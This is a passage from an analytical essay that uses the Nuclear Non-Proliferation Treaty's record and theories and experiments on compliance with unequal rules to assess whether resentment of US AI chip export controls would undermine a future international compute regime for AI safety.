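# Unequal Nonproliferation Regimes, Compliance and Legitimacy: What the Nuclear Treaty Implies for AI Compute Controls

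## The treaty's two classes of states and the question for AI chips

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), an international agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Its members fall into two classes. Five of them, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, are nuclear-weapon states and still have their arsenals. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its nuclear industry. The NPT is probably the best-known discriminatory regime, meaning a set of international rules that gives different states different rights by name, date or status.

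Even so, almost every country has joined the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them when he spoke and nine have them now, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Scholars disagree about how much the treaty did to limit the spread.

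The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to some countries, especially China. Some people who work on AI governance argue that resentment of these restrictions would stop a later international regime for AI safety from working. Their argument depends on how states treat rules they find unfair, and the NPT offers more than half a century of evidence on that question.

### What each class promises

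The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes in full, has eleven articles. Its unequal treatment of states is mostly in Articles I, II, III and IX.

Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state promises not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them. The five nuclear-weapon states are privileged because Article II binds only the other states and no article obliges the five to stop building weapons. Neither Article I nor Article II gives them a right to those weapons.

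Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear material. Safeguards are inspections and the accounting behind them. They must cover all "source or special fissionable material", in practice chiefly uranium and plutonium, in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. The article's second paragraph bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

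Article IV sets out part of what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return. It affirms an "inalienable right" of all members to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", so long as they respect Articles I and II. Members also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with particular regard for developing regions. The article doesn't specify quantities or suppliers, which leaves members plenty of room to dispute who owes what to whom.

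Article VI, the disarmament clause, commits every member, nuclear-armed or not, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. This is looser than a promise by the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm, which is how summaries often present it. *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, a guide from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy and research group, comes close to doing so. Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Article III, by contrast, gives a non-nuclear-weapon state eighteen months from the start of negotiations on its safeguards agreement to bring that agreement into force.

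Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it first tested in 1964, but India, which first tested in 1974, cannot qualify unless the treaty is amended. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board at the time, so any one of the five can block it.

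Article X covers withdrawal and duration. A member may withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the departing state judges its own reasons. It must give three months' notice to the other members and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of those events. The article also provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority would choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the members chose indefinite extension. The non-nuclear-weapon states no longer had a future renewal date at which to bargain, and their strongest remaining threat was to leave.

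Many of them deny that in doing so they agreed to two permanent classes. Members hold a review conference roughly every five years. An early draft of the outcome document for the May 2026 conference included the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' meeting record, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), shows that negotiators had dropped this principle by the fourth revision.

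### Who belongs, and the dispute over North Korea

The United Nations counts 191 members of the treaty, and the Arms Control Association counts 190, or 191 with North Korea. Without North Korea, the members are five nuclear-weapon states and 185 others. Palestine was the latest to join, in 2015, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work for diplomats.

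Four states have never joined: India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons. The other three are the important holdouts. The cut-off date is an obstacle for them, in addition to any reasons of security and principle they have for staying out, because it means they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. They would have to dismantle their weapons and open their nuclear material to the IAEA. South Africa joined this way in 1991.

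It is unclear whether North Korea is still a member of the treaty. On 12 March 1993 its government gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the decision one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. The Arms Control Association knows of no definitive legal opinion on the question. If North Korea's argument fails, a fresh three-month notice would have run out on 10 April 2003, and NTI, a research group in Washington, records a "generally held view" that the withdrawal took effect then. The treaty's members have never issued a statement saying so.

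Kucia, in *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*, reported that the treaty's three depositary governments, the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, could not agree on North Korea's status at a meeting in Geneva that spring. The chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, took custody of the country's nameplate so that the meeting would not have to decide. North Korea has since tested six nuclear devices. In May 2026 its UN envoy declared that it was not bound by the treaty, according to the Canadian news channel CP24 (*North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026).

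### Joining, staying, complying and supporting

Whether the NPT has worked depends on what one counts, and discussions of it often run four different outcomes together.

Joining is a single act, ratification or accession, and here the treaty has done about as well as any treaty could.

Staying in the treaty means not using Article X, its withdrawal clause. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal in more than fifty years, though Iran may follow. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) quoted Ebrahim Azizi, head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, as saying in November 2026 that deputies had registered several withdrawal bills and would act quickly once the leadership agreed. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense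 debate in Iranian society and its ruling circles. The United States and Israel had begun striking Iran in February, and a senior Iranian security official tied withdrawal to a renewal of the fighting.

Complying means behaving as the rule requires, whatever the motive. CSIS lists five members that tried to cheat in secret: Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq. That is a small number out of about 185, but it includes only those that were caught, and Iraq nearly escaped notice. After the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces found a complete Iraqi weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA reckons 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb. A high rate of compliance also does not show by itself that the treaty restrains anyone, because a government that does not want a bomb complies by doing nothing. Some breaches are harmless, such as those of Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and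 Somalia, which still have no safeguards agreement long after the deadline in Article III.

The last outcome, support for stricter rules, requires more of a government because it must act, for example by accepting new inspections, refusing a profitable export or voting to penalise a violator. The clearest measure of this support is adoption of the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do. The IAEA drew it up after the discovery in Iraq, and it was approved in 1997. The James Martin Center counts 144 states with a protocol in force and another 12 that have signed but not ratified one. Almost three decades after the protocol's approval, roughly a quarter of the treaty's members therefore have none in force.

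The review conferences show the same weakness. The one in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome document, and its members could not agree even to ask North Korea to disarm. Sethi and Samudra (2026) recount that Russia, supported by Iran, objected to such language because "this issue is closed", and that the final draft no longer mentioned North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. Russia is one of the five privileged members, so resentment among the states without weapons does not explain all of this.

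So a regime can succeed on the first three outcomes and fail on the fourth, with states obeying old rules for years while refusing to write new ones. After the 2026 conference ended without agreement, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, pointed out that the legal obligations remained in place. A regime can also achieve some of the first three outcomes without the others. Iran joined and has so far stayed, but in 2025 the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance.

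### Chip controls and a compute regime

Chip controls are export rules, mainly American, that restrict who may buy advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The US government introduced the core of the current system in October 2022 and has tightened and loosened it since. A company needs a licence to sell a listed chip or machine to a listed destination, and officials can refuse to grant one. The government justifies the rules mainly on national security grounds. Unlike members of the NPT, the countries whose purchases are restricted have made no commitments under these rules.

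A safety-based compute regime is a hypothetical international arrangement that would limit or monitor large-scale AI computing ("compute") to reduce dangers that all countries share, such as the loss of human control over a very capable system. States might declare their large data centres, admit inspectors to count the chips, or accept a ceiling on the computing power used to train one model. The same limits could apply to everyone, or the countries already ahead could keep rights that the rest give up, as in the NPT. Either way, the regime would depend heavily on support for stricter rules, because chips and training methods improve and any fixed limit would soon need revising.

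### The inference in dispute

The argument that today's chip controls will spoil a later safety regime runs as follows:

1. Governments that chip controls shut out see the denial as unfair.
2. States do not sustain regimes that they see as unfair.
3. So a later safety-based compute regime, which would need those governments, will fail.

Premise 2 is a claim about legitimacy, meaning that those bound by a rule believe they ought to obey it, regardless of any penalty or reward. People in nuclear diplomacy make the same claim about their treaty. At her press conference in May 2026, Nakamitsu told the five nuclear-weapon states that it was simply wrong to assume others would keep their nonproliferation promises if the five did not carry out Article VI. A sceptic would answer that governments keep such promises because of alliances, threats, or a lack of interest in the bomb, and that they mostly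 use complaints about fairness to justify decisions they have made for other reasons.

This second premise is the one that the nuclear record can test. The NPT is explicitly unequal, and if its members resented that and sustained the treaty anyway, the premise is false as a general rule. The result depends on what "sustain" means. The membership figures are already strong evidence against the premise if it means joining, staying and complying. But if it means supporting stricter rules, the premise survives, at least until someone shows that the missing protocols and failed conferences have other causes. The test also needs evidence that members found the treaty unfair, because a government that considered Articles IV and VI a fair return for forgoing nuclear weapons was not putting up with injustice.

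Only what governments say and do about chips can settle Premise 1, because the nuclear record does not bear on it. The NPT's membership is also little evidence for or against the unstated step between the second line and the third, that governments would carry a grievance over from one set of rules to another with a different purpose. Supplier groups, which are informal clubs of exporting states that agree which technology to withhold and from whom, are a closer nuclear parallel for that step because some of them later admitted countries they had once shut out.

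## Theories of why states obey rules they call unfair

Scholars of international relations disagree about what usually leads a government to keep to a treaty it has complained about for decades. Some point to a sense of obligation, some to the habits of bureaucracies, some to penalties and the great powers that impose them, and some to what each government expects others to do. Only the obligation view gives much direct support to the claim that states do not sustain regimes they see as unfair, and even that support is weaker than it looks.

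### Obligation and fairness

Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, sorted the motives for obeying a rule into coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. A coerced state obeys because it fears punishment by someone stronger, and it ends up worse off than before. A self-interested state obeys because it has concluded that no available alternative would serve it better. A state that regards a rule as legitimate has made the rule part of how it defines its interests, so it complies out of habit and would need a special reason to stop.

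All three motives lead to the same behaviour, so, as Hurd warned, researchers cannot tell them apart by counting how often states comply. He described other evidence to look for. If states comply because they are coerced, the enforcers should be spending heavily on surveillance, and compliance should drop when surveillance lapses. Self-interested members should keep reassessing whether membership benefits them and leave as soon as they have a better option. If members think a rule is legitimate, even those who break it may feel a need to justify their conduct under it. North Korea's government did something like this in 2003, when it offered a legal argument for leaving the nuclear treaty at a day's notice. But a government can make a legal argument without believing it, and Hurd conceded that no such test is conclusive.

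Hurd also doubted that believing an institution is legitimate is the same as believing it is just. A diplomat can think the NPT's two classes are unfair and still think that her government, having signed, ought to keep its word. A government's complaint that a rule is unfair is therefore not in itself evidence that it feels free to break the rule. Hurd cites the international lawyer Thomas Franck, who suggested in 1990 that world politics is the best place to observe obedience from obligation, because no world government compels it. The NPT is a less clear case, since powerful states have punished some of its violators.

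Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, ties legitimacy more closely to fairness. She argues that members can accept unequal rules if the inequality has a principled basis. In the NPT that basis was a bargain under which most states would forgo nuclear weapons while the five nuclear-weapon states worked towards giving theirs up. The inequality could last a long time, but it had to end eventually. She argues that the non-nuclear-weapon states now believe the treaty, which they expected to lead to a disarmed world, has become a way of managing the existing arsenals. Their other grievances are that the IAEA must inspect them while no institution monitors disarmament, that only some of them are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, and that supplier states have pressed them to give up enriching uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel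 or material for a bomb.

Tannenwald expects aggrieved members to stay in the treaty rather than rush to build weapons, but to withhold their help by refusing stronger safeguards, tighter rules on withdrawal and international arrangements for producing nuclear fuel. She also expects them to care less about violations by Iran and North Korea than the United States would like. This fits the treaty's record of near-universal membership and stalled reform, but she already knew that record when she wrote, so the fit is not an independent test. She grants that security threats and economic interests may explain some of the refusals. If she is right, disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states should raise other states' support for nonproliferation, which scholars call the linkage hypothesis.

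Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, argued in the Hiroshima Report (2013) that the treaty needs a balance of duties that its members consider fair. He cited research in fields from child psychology to experimental economics finding that people care about justice. Those findings concern individuals, though, and a foreign ministry may not act the same way.

Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, was more sceptical in an essay for the Hudson Institute. He thought it odd that people so often argue about the nuclear case in moral terms, since competition between those who have a military technology and those who want it is nothing new. Tannenwald quotes the harsher view that the fairness complaint is "a cynical rationalization" for seeking dangerous capabilities. She answers that governments with no interest in the bomb regularly make the same complaint. This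 is a good reply to the charge that complainers secretly want weapons, but it does not rule out other selfish motives. A government that wants no bomb may still want to avoid the cost of inspections or protect its nuclear exports.

### Management or enforcement

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assumed that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They acknowledged that this was an assumption, and thought that statistics could prove neither it nor its cynical opposite. They gave several reasons to find it plausible. Officials have limited time, and following an existing rule takes less effort than reassessing its pros and cons every year. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests and need not sign those that don't. And officials, like other people, mostly accept that they should obey the law.

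If that is right, most breaches are not deliberate. Chayes and Chayes blamed vague treaty language, governments too weak to keep their promises, and the time large changes take. The three members with long-overdue safeguards agreements seem to fit the second explanation. The remedies are clearer rules, technical help, openness and a lot of persuasion. Chayes and Chayes compared treaties to speed limits on American highways, where the police tolerate driving perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and focus on keeping violations within bounds.

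They wrote that where violations are endemic, the original bargain probably did not reflect the interests of those who had to live under it. An unequal treaty can therefore last if the weaker members got enough in return. Their nuclear examples, however, involve more coercion than this theory does. They report that American pressure in the 1970s ended projects in South Korea and Taiwan to build reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and that members of the nuclear treaty faced severe treatment when they appeared to deviate from it.

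Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties but denied that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. A high rate of compliance may only mean that a treaty demands little, because states choose which treaties to write and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to keep breaking. They illustrated this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music.

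They measure difficulty by "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the link between depth and enforcement with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if left alone. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. A 5 per cent cut needs a threat of two periods of retaliation. With the numbers they chose, even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The punishment only has to make the cheat lose at least as much as it gained, and they write that fairness and justice "must take a back seat to the correct disincentive".

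Downs and colleagues found some support for this in trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, members had authorised retaliation only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also set up the World Trade Organization, with a nearly automatic right to retaliate. The evidence from arms control is less clear. Washington and Moscow made deep cuts around the end of the Cold War under treaties with little enforcement, which looks like a counterexample. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody could say how many weapons it would otherwise have built. The reply is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in their measure, which depends on knowing what would have happened without the treaty.

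By this measure the NPT is deep for a government with a weapons programme under way and shallow for one that never wanted a bomb. If Downs and colleagues are right, compliance by governments that never wanted a bomb is weak evidence of how much unfairness states will tolerate. Better evidence comes from the few states that could have built weapons and wanted to. A ceiling on the computing power used to train AI models would be just as uneven, deep for the few countries able to exceed it and shallow for the rest.

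Management and enforcement are partly compatible. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Pauly 2021) argues that governments caught pursuing a bomb are more likely to return to compliance if they can deny that they ever left it. Denial spares them "audience costs", the political damage of being seen to back down. It is often believable because nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses. On this view, ambiguity can help coercion work, although Chayes and Chayes regarded it as a source of violations.

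### Two superpowers and a grand bargain

The theories above do not specify who enforces the rules. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union enforced them together. The early spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted both countries' alliances, and both wanted to stop it. Coe and Vaynman compare the result to a cartel, whose leading members collude to make the others comply. They find signs of this collusion in the negotiation and enforcement of the NPT, and support for the theory in a data set of how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply. Great-power pressure is also central to Rebecca Davis Gibbons's account, but there it comes from the United States.

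Coe and Vaynman's cartel theory explains compliance through power, but also through consent. They hold that the superpowers could coerce only some states, and only if most of the others complied voluntarily under a "grand bargain". Coercion and consent therefore depend on each other. If many governments decided that the bargain was no longer worth keeping, there would be too many states to coerce. This gives consent a smaller role than Tannenwald does, and states may consent because the bargain benefits them rather than because they think it is just.

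The theory also implies that enforcement should weaken if the great powers quarrel, even if every non-nuclear-weapon state is content. Russia's objection in May 2026 to asking North Korea to disarm is the sort of behaviour one would expect in that case.

### A compliance inequality

Most of these motives fit into one inequality. A state complies if

**pS + M + L ≥ B**

where

- p is the chance that others detect a violation,
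- S is the penalty they would then impose,
- M is the value of the membership benefits that a violator gives up,
- L is the weight the state gives to the rule's legitimacy, and
- B is what it would gain by violating.

Comparing pS with B is ordinary deterrence logic, which Hurd describes as common to coercion and self-interest. M includes, for example, help with nuclear power.

A government with B = 10, S = 12 and M = 2 faces an expected penalty of 7.2 at p = 0.6. Membership benefits bring the total to 9.2, which is less than 10, so the government violates if L = 0. If L = 1, the total is 10.2 and it complies. At p = 0.8 the expected penalty rises to 9.6 and the total to 11.6, so the government complies even if L = 0.

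With these numbers, a legitimacy weight of 1 changes the decision only if p lies between about 0.58 and 0.67. Below that range the government violates the treaty anyway, and above it the penalty and the membership benefits are enough to make it comply. Most NPT members are probably far from this range. A government that sees little use for a bomb, with B = 1, complies even if nobody is watching and it thinks the treaty is deeply unfair, because membership alone is worth 2 to it. Legitimacy can therefore decide only the marginal cases, but these may be the ones that matter, since a single new nuclear power can change the security of a whole region.

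L can also be negative, for instance if leaders believe defying an unjust rule is honourable or if their public rewards defiance. At p = 0.7, the same government complies when L = 0, with a total of 10.4, and violates when L = −1. Resentment can therefore change a decision, but again only when the other terms nearly balance.

The inequality makes two simplifications. First, it counts M as lost whenever a state violates, whereas a secret violator keeps its benefits until someone finds out. Multiplying M by p as well raises the detection chance needed for compliance without legitimacy from about 0.67 to 0.71, but doesn't change the argument. Second, it treats L as a separate term, and Hurd's objection to this is more serious. On his account, a government that accepts a rule as legitimate comes to see its own interests differently, so B itself shrinks, or nobody in the government does the calculation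 at all. When a technically capable state shows no interest in a bomb, its B may be low partly because of the treaty, or it may have been low all along. The two cases would look the same in a count of compliant states.

### How violations can spread

The inequality treats each state alone, but one government's gain from a bomb may depend on whether its neighbours have one. Kaplow (2013), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, built a theory on this dependence. In this theory, each state complies only if it thinks enough other states are complying. It cannot see exactly what the others are doing, so it estimates their compliance, first from the treaty's design, especially its inspections, and later from the treaty's track record. News of violations lowers the estimate, and if the estimate falls below the level the state requires, the state violates the treaty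 too.

A few defections can spread like this. Suppose that ten states belong to a treaty:

- State A violates whatever the others do.
- State B violates once it sees one violator, C once it sees two, and D once it sees three.
- Each of the other six violates only once it sees six.

A's violation leads B, then C, then D to violate, while the other six states keep complying. If C were slightly more patient and waited for three violators, the process would stop after A and B. If instead two of the last six were less patient and waited for only four, they would follow D. The remaining four would then see six violators and violate too, and the treaty would collapse. Small differences in a few governments' patience produce two, four or ten violators.

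Kaplow expects some treaties to decline in this kind of spiral until they survive as "zombie institutions" that restrain nobody. Others grow stronger because each year without a known violation reassures their members. But he says a clean record is reassuring only if inspections can catch cheats. Iraq's record, for example, looked clean before 1991. Where overall compliance is high, as in the NPT, states already inclined to build weapons should react most to news of violations. Kaplow's own statistical tests on nuclear programmes support the theory.

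States that comply only if others do often mean their neighbours. In the early 1960s, the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what conditions they would give up the right to develop nuclear weapons. Kaplow notes that most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did. Such a state will care much more about one violation next door than about several on another continent. Chayes and Chayes also thought that treaties could have a tipping point, but they expected committed members to defend a treaty energetically when it came close to one. None of North Korea's neighbours has so far followed it out of the NPT.

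Fairness plays no part in Kaplow's mechanism. He uses "reciprocity" to mean only that one state's compliance depends on that of others, and he counts a member as a violator if it seeks nuclear weapons. A government could resent the five nuclear-weapon states and still comply indefinitely because its neighbours do. But if governments also count a failure to disarm under Article VI as a violation, the treaty's record would include a continuing breach by its most powerful members, and both that record and resentment would make governments less likely to comply.

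### Resentment among the other members

In the inequality, L refers to the state that is tempted to violate. Other states' views of legitimacy can also matter, because they can affect p and S. The chance of detection, p, depends on how much access governments give inspectors and how much intelligence they share. The penalty, S, depends on whether trading partners apply sanctions and whether members of the IAEA's board and the UN Security Council vote for them.

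Even a government that cares nothing for legitimacy can end up violating a treaty because other members find it unfair. With B = 10, M = 2, p = 0.8 and S = 12, such a government has a total of 11.6 and complies. If the other members block better inspections, so that p is only 0.7, the total falls to 10.4 and the government still complies. If they instead enforce sanctions half-heartedly, so that S is 11, the total is 10.8 and it also complies. If they do both, the total falls to 9.7, below B, and it violates.

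According to Tannenwald, aggrieved members refuse stronger safeguards, which corresponds to the fall in p, and care less about violators, which corresponds to the fall in S. Hurd gives a general reason to expect both behaviours. He argues that coercion can produce obedience but also breeds resentment, and that it works poorly for tasks that require initiative or enthusiasm. Tracing a suspicious shipment of machine parts requires some of both, and it is difficult to punish a government for making less effort.

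This indirect route is the most plausible way to defend the claim that unfair regimes fail, but it depends on two conditions. First, the uncooperative members must be ones whose cooperation matters. A missing Additional Protocol in a country with no nuclear industry barely changes p, whereas a major trading partner that ignores sanctions can change S considerably. Second, those members must be acting out of resentment at the regime's unfairness. If governments refuse inspections because of the expense, or keep trading with a violator because the trade is lucrative, a fairer treaty would not change their behaviour.

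### Rival predictions

All of these theories are compatible with high compliance under an unequal treaty, so the NPT's compliance rate is not evidence for one over the others. The theories differ on when members violate the rules, who punishes violators, and what makes governments accept stricter rules.

| Theory | Why states comply | What to expect under an unequal treaty | Evidence against it |
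|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (Hurd, Tannenwald) | They believe they ought to | Aggrieved members stay but refuse new duties; disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states raises their support | Aggrieved members accept stricter rules as readily as contented ones, or disarmament changes nothing |
| Management (Chayes and Chayes) | The bargain suited them, and following it became routine | Most breaches come from vague rules or weak administration, and help or persuasion ends them | The serious breaches are mostly deliberate and secret |
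| Enforcement (Downs and colleagues) | Most give up little, and penalties restrain the rest | States that want weapons comply only if the threatened penalty outweighs the gain; deeper rules need stronger penalties | States give up weapons they want without facing a serious penalty |
| Collusion (Coe and Vaynman) | The superpowers jointly coerce some, and most accept the bargain | Pressure on violators is strong when the great powers cooperate and weak when they quarrel | Pressure does not vary with relations between the great powers |
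| Track record (Kaplow) | They expect enough others to comply | Discovered violations lead to more, mainly among states already inclined to build weapons | Such states do not react to news of violations |

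## Surveys and laboratory experiments on fairness and compliance

Nobody can directly observe how much weight a government gives to a rule's legitimacy, the term L in the compliance inequality. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the penalty and the chance of detection, then vary how people become subject to a rule and see whether their behaviour changes. Survey experiments apply the same method to opinions by showing randomly chosen groups of respondents different arguments about a treaty and comparing their answers.

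### Imposed rules and chosen rules

In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) put 102 students at the University of St. Gallen into anonymous groups of three. Each student had 20 points, worth about $0.45 apiece, to keep or put into a common pot. Every point in the pot paid each member half a point, so the group gained from a contribution but the contributor lost. Under the rule, anyone who put in fewer than 20 points lost a fixed number of points, either 4 or 14.

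A student who kept everything gained 10 points before any penalty, so a selfish student would obey the rule with the 14-point penalty and break the one with the 4-point penalty. In the inequality, B is 10, detection is certain and there are no membership benefits. A student facing the mild penalty therefore obeys only if something other than money is worth at least 6 points, or about $2.70. The experimenters imposed the penalties on 42 students and let the other 60 decide on them by majority vote in each group.

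| Penalty | Average contribution, rule imposed | Average contribution, rule adopted by vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | n/a |
| 4 points | 38% | 64% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% |

Under the mild penalty, voting raised contributions by 26 percentage points. If voting had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred, so the evidence is suggestive rather than overwhelming. Under the severe penalty, voting made almost no difference because nearly everyone complied anyway. The published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), reports the same pattern for mild penalties.

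Tyran and Feld think voting worked by changing what the students expected of each other. A student expected the other two members to contribute about 25 per cent of their points if neither had voted for the mild rule, and about 95 per cent if both had. Students who expected more from others also gave more. This is closer to Kaplow's theory of mutual expectations than to obedience from a sense of obligation.

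Such experiments are hard to interpret because groups that adopt a rule contain more people who like it, and those people might have cooperated anyway. To deal with this, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had 276 students at Brown University play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After ten rounds the students voted, in groups of four, on whether to fine a player who defected against a cooperator. A computer then chose at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it also chose at random whether to impose the fine. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, some because their group had chosen it and others because the computer had.

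Among students who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round if their group had chosen it and 58 per cent if the computer had. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent. Only 17 students had voted against a fine that their group then adopted, so the 41 per cent figure is rough. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, by contrast, students who had voted against the mild rule gave as much once it passed as those who had voted for it. Which result is right matters for a treaty, because the governments most likely to violate it may be those that never wanted the rule.

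*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019), which shares two authors with the original study, reanalysed the Brown data with a different correction for selection. It put the effect of choosing the fine at 13 percentage points, compared with an uncorrected gap of 22. It also reported a new experiment in which 216 students at the University of York added up two-digit numbers for a flat £8 or for 25 pence per correct answer. After the same correction, students paid per answer averaged about 45 correct answers if their group had voted for that scheme and 41 if the computer had picked it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

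The York students' pay did not depend on what anyone else did, and Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei suggest that this is why voting had no clear effect. In the Brown game, even with the fine, a player could expect to earn more by cooperating only if they were about 94 per cent sure that the other would cooperate too. A vote for the fine could give players some of that confidence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the computer imposed the fine, telling students whether a majority had wanted it did not change their behaviour.

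Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, used a common-pot game much like Tyran and Feld's and again found that a rule with a weak penalty raised contributions when players chose it by vote. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, found a contrary result when they grouped together people who had behaved uncooperatively in a common-pot game. These groups generally made the high contributions that the rules demanded when the experimenters imposed monitoring and large punishments, but they did not reach high levels of cooperation when they could vote on the rules. Governments that want a bomb are probably more like these players than like an average group of students, and the experiment suggests that consent does little to restrain them.

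### When one player has more power

The rules in these experiments applied equally to every player, so they tested the effect of having a say in a rule, not the effect of the rule's fairness. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman acknowledged that their results might differ in a game that treated players unequally. Experiments that give one player special powers more closely resemble the NPT's inequality.

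Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) ran such an experiment in Uganda, reported in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives played a variant of the common-pot game. A monitor had authority to punish, and the farmers responded more to a monitor they had elected than to one chosen at random. The result is more persuasive than another one from students because the farmers belonged to working organisations. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) combined games with observational data on 1,541 farmers from 50 Ugandan communities. Its sample is so similar that the study should not count as an independent replication.

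People may even create the inequality themselves. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which members of some groups could transfer their power to punish to other players. These groups sustained cooperation because cooperators who did not want to punish gave their power to players who did, while groups in which everyone kept equal power failed to stop free riding.

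The effect of punishment on cooperation also depends on what the punisher gains. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues, in which leaders' punishments increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from punishing. By analogy, a government that believes the United States restricts chips to protect its own lead would be less willing to cooperate with the controls than one that accepts the stated security reasons.

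But fairer treatment doesn't always produce more cooperation. In *A Simple Twist of Fate*, Fatas compared games in which citizens could vote for or against a policymaker with games in which they could not. Voting led policymakers to share the proceeds of the common pot more equally, but citizens contributed about the same amount with or without a vote.

The NPT is a mixed case by these standards. Each non-nuclear-weapon state ratified the treaty for itself, which is stronger consent than a majority vote, but nobody elected the five nuclear-weapon states. The restricted countries never agreed to chip controls, which are therefore much closer to an imposed rule. If the laboratory results carry over to governments, resentment should reduce compliance with chip controls mainly where enforcement is weak. A later compute regime that governments negotiated and joined would be a chosen rule, even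 if chip controls came first. None of these experiments tested whether resentment of an imposed rule makes people less willing to obey a different rule they choose later.

### Public opinion on nuclear treaties

Most survey experiments on nuclear agreements concern the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans the weapons for all members equally. These experiments measure whether people want their country to join, not whether it would comply.

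Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans. Some respondents read no argument against the treaty. Others read one of three criticisms from the US government, or a cue about the opposition of their social group. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, re-ran the analysis on the original data and found no major coding errors. The estimated falls in support were:

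- 19.1 percentage points for the criticism that the treaty has weak verification and enforcement;
- 17.0 points for the criticism that the United States needs its weapons for protection against other nuclear powers;
- 10.4 points for the group cue;
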